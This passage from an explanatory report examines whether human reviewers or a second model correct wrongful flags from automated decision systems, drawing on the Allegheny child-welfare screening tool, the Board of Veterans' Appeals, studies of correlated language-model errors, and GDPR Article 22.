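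Verification may also make the people left out look more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people want help with sensitive security work, and 10 of them are attackers. If a program approves 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, the unapproved group contains 99 defenders and, on average, 9.5 attackers. Attackers then make up almost 9% of that group, compared with 1% of the original 1,000. An operator that sets its filters by the share of attackers would have reason to make them stricter for that group, even though the defenders in it had done nothing differently.

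Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of Mythos's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which scans code the customer owns and returns flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't use the scan to ask Mythos for an attack, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust them as much. But it is available only on Claude's Enterprise plan, and it can't help with tasks its designers didn't include. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which may help some volunteer projects whose developers can't get access themselves.

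## Whether a second review corrects a wrong flag

A second review corrects a wrongful flag only if the reviewer can see that the flag is wrong and has the power to reverse it. Michigan's investigators often used the same averaged wages as the software, and HMRC's staff had little information beyond the match with travel records. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania had more information, and a computer fault later let researchers measure how they used it.

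### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call workers decide whether to investigate each report of suspected child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. It uses public records, such as earlier contacts with child welfare, the courts and health services, to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again. Workers see one score from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

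The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores based on incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

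The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated score met the mandatory level, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers chose not to investigate 34% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. This shows some ability to recognise wrong labels, but the other 57% of wrong labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the caller may have described something serious, and a family whose correct score was 17 was still high-risk by the model's estimate.

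Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. The difference is clear among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

| Recalculated score | Reports investigated | Investigated reports that led to a new child-welfare case |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
| The same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

When the displayed score was too high, workers were noticeably less likely to investigate, but only if the score was in the top range. The study therefore offers better evidence that reviewers catch missed violations than that they correct wrongful flags. One possible explanation is that a worker who dismisses a high score may be blamed if the child is later hurt, while few people hear about an unnecessary visit. But reviewers don't always lean towards the harsher decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, who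 tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too severe and to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

In this study, a wrong score means one calculated from incorrect data. A score calculated from correct data can still misjudge a family, and the comparison does not measure how often workers noticed such misjudgments. Some recalculated scores also differed because information about the adults had changed after the call, so workers could not always have known the correct data at the time.

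### Why the workers could resist

The workers had information that the score lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data when the model received zeros. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these are the likely reasons the workers succeeded, but could not test them separately. They point out that workers hired after the tool arrived, who had never had to interpret the records alone, might rely on it more.

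The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the data behind each score might have helped workers spot the fault, or it might have led them to think they didn't need to open the records. Workers corrected individual decisions but apparently didn't discover why the scores were wrong. An agency could learn more from such corrections by asking staff to record why they disagreed with a score. If staff repeatedly noted that a family's history was missing, the agency could identify the data fault and fix it for every family.

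### Deference and selective use

Citron wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias, which can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm despite evidence against it, or to overlook a real problem because the computer raised no alarm. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely too heavily on computers when tasks are complex or time is short, and are more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of ignoring good advice from software after seeing it fail.

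Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews whether officials can catch an algorithm's mistakes and concludes that most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. Green argues that a promise of human oversight can therefore make matters worse, because it gives agencies false confidence in a poor system and lets them and their suppliers blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors. He proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

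In Allegheny, trained workers with independent information corrected some mistakes but let through 57% of wrong labels. That is too many for a reliable safeguard, so the results do not refute Green.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and described it as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, either in the two experiments with members of the public or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. This complicates the idea that people trust computers more than other advisers, but participants may still have deferred too much to both.

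In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern. But they took part shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory decisions on childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to bias.

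Reviewers who overrule a tool selectively can undo the benefit of review for the people who most need it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, they found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

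Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were less prone to it than a similar sample of the general public. But cadets differ from the public in more than their training, so the comparison can't show how much training alone would help content moderators or benefit officials.

An employer could test its own reviewers by adding some known mistakes to their normal caseload and randomly choosing whether they see the software's recommendation. The same test would work for reviewers assisted by a language model, whose fluent explanation of a wrong flag might be more persuasive than a score alone. The employer would need to step in before any planted mistake affected a real person.

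### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years it randomly chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for an extra check by full-time staff attorneys. If an attorney found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. No algorithm was involved, but the random selection makes this an unusually good test of whether a further review prevents mistakes.

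In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of almost 600,000 cases to compare decisions that went through this check with decisions that did not. They found no appreciable effect on remands, the cases a court sends back to the Board to decide again. The attorneys checked only a small share of drafts, but that can't explain the result, because the study compared checked decisions with unchecked ones rather than the Board's overall results before and after the check began.

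Ho and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the programme's other purpose, measuring the Board's accuracy. An attorney who reported more errors would help veterans but lower the Board's published accuracy rate. In a passage quoted by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, they call the results "a sobering picture" of an agency's ability to check its own work.

The Board continued to report high accuracy. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* strongly disputes the Board's claim that it was 94% accurate in 2018, when it decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than in 2017. Congress's audit office, GAO, later found that the Board still lacked a process for understanding the causes of its most common errors and remands.

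An enforcer can avoid this conflict by having one team correct decisions and having people with no stake in the accuracy rate measure it on a separate random sample.

### When a second model helps

A second model costs far less than a human reviewer and could check every flag. How much it helps depends on how often it repeats the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model wrongly flags 100 people. A second model that errs independently might wrongly flag 10 of them again, while one with the same weaknesses might wrongly flag 80.

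The average may not show which users benefit. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, 4,000 of the 8,775 wrongful flags fell on atypical legitimate users. Suppose the service drops any flag the second model rejects, and that this model shares the first one's difficulty with atypical users but judges typical users independently.

| Group | Wrongful flags at first | Share repeated | Wrongful flags left | Risk for a legitimate user |
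|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical users | 4,000 | 80% | 3,200 | Falls from 10% to 8% |
| Typical users | 4,775 | 10% | About 480 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.05% |

The second model removes 58% of all wrongful flags, but atypical users receive 87% of the remaining ones, up from 46%. They are also 160 times as likely as typical users to be wrongly flagged, up from 20 times.

The second model may also reject correct flags. If it dropped 10% of them, the service would miss another 450 of the 5,000 violators.

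A second model is most useful if it has different information from the first, such as the information HMRC got from payroll records. Training it on the first model's mistakes that were found on appeal may also help. Running the same text through another model from a similar source is much less likely to help.

Some services might use a second model only to choose which flags people review, sending them those on which the two models disagree. In the example, reviewers would never see the 3,200 atypical users whom both models wrongly flag. The service would also need to send reviewers a random sample of the flags on which the models agree.

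### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so using better models for both flagging and review could reduce mistakes but make the reviewing model less likely to catch those that remain.

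*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If they chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, two models would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

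AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of events in 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate, unbiased forecasters reduces the typical error by only about 8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 32% when the correlation is 0.2.

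None of these tests measures how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. An enforcer needs that figure because a flag is either right or wrong, so two models that are both wrong about it always give the same answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that comes closer. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each wrongly flag ten of 100 harmless posts. If they share one mistake, the second model repeats 10% of the first model's mistakes, and the measure is 1/19, or 5%, because at least one model is wrong about 19 posts. If they share eight, the second model repeats 80% of the first model's mistakes, and the measure is 8/12, or 67%.

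An operator can measure how often the second model upholds wrong flags by running it on a sample of flags that people have carefully checked. The sample should include correct flags too, since a model that rejected every flag would never uphold a wrong one. It should also include enough atypical users to calculate a separate rate for them.

### The time it takes to review everything

Human review takes a lot of staff time. In the million-user example, reviewing all 13,275 flags at ten minutes each would take about 2,200 hours, or about 74 weeks for one reviewer who spent 30 hours a week on cases. If the service produced that many flags every month, it would need about 17 reviewers.

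The staff time looks more reasonable when divided by the number of mistakes that reviewers correct. If they catch 80% of the 8,775 wrongful flags, review takes about 19 minutes per correction. Low precision, the usual complaint about such systems, makes review more worthwhile because reviewers find a mistake in most of the files they open.

Pressure to work faster can remove this benefit without hurting the figures managers look at. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each flag instead of ten, and catch only 40% of the wrongful ones. Each correction still takes 19 minutes and the team clears the queue in half the time, but 3,510 more people remain wrongly flagged.

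Rushing the original decisions can also create more work for reviewers. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the number of veterans waiting for a higher-level review of their benefit claims has doubled since President Trump took office. Such a queue can grow because the agency makes more decisions, makes worse ones or falls behind on reviews, so its length doesn't measure the error rate. But if a review comes a year late, a veteran without benefits has already suffered much of the harm it could have prevented.

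### Which flags to review first

A service that can't review everything should start with the flags where a reviewer's time prevents the most harm. For each flag, let w be the probability that it is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer would notice, H the harm of leaving the mistake in place and t the review time in minutes. The harm prevented per minute is then:

w × c × H / t

The figures in this table are invented.

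| Flag | w | c | H | t | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | 50% | 80% | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Close an account | 20% | 60% | 100 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Stop a benefit, when the reviewer has only the data match | 50% | 10% | 60 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Stop a benefit, when the reviewer also has payroll records | 50% | 50% | 60 | 15 | 1.0 |

Many services send reviewers the cases the software is least certain about. In this example, that rule would put a post removal ahead of an account closure, because it depends only on w. The formula puts the closure first, even though it is less likely to be a mistake and takes ten times as long to check. In the last two rows, which concern the same decision, checking the payroll makes each review slower but more than triples its value, so giving reviewers better information can be worth more than hiring more reviewers.

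The chance that a reviewer would notice a mistake, c, is the hardest of these to estimate. The learning-to-defer methods tested on bank cases are meant to predict it. A full calculation would also subtract the harm when a reviewer wrongly clears a real violation.

The software's own score is a poor guide to w for atypical legitimate users. A student whose natural style closely resembles AI writing gets a high score, so a service that reviews only borderline cases would skip her case as obvious. Regularly reviewing a random sample of high-scoring flags would show how often this happens.

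Reviewers should check a decision before it takes effect if the harm would be hard to undo, such as a family being unable to pay its rent. They can check it afterwards if the service can fully reverse the action within hours and nobody is in danger in the meantime.

### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes it as a general ban. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

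Having an employee approve an automated decision does not by itself exempt a company from Article 22. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Allegheny's call workers would probably meet this standard if it applied in Pennsylvania, but an official with ten seconds, no other records and no power to disagree would not.

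How often staff overrule the software is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether a second review corrects wrong flags. Reviewers who agree with 99% of flags may be approving them without checking, or the flags may be very accurate. Giving the reviewers some flags already known to be wrong would distinguish the two explanations.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could be making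 automated decisions itself if its customers nearly always follow the scores.

Article 22 does not cover many of the people whom automated systems wrongly flag, because a declined purchase or a deleted post may not have a significant enough effect. The article also regulates how an organisation makes decisions but does not limit how often they are wrong. Reviewers as careful as Allegheny's could follow the guidelines and still leave most wrong labels in place.

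The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council, which represents the member states, moved back towards the existing wording. Its May 2026 draft would keep people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But according to an explanatory passage in the draft, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it, which would make the contract exception easier to use. The next draft, in June, left both parts unchanged (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

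The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org, in *Digitaler Omnibus*, still referred to planned changes to the GDPR.
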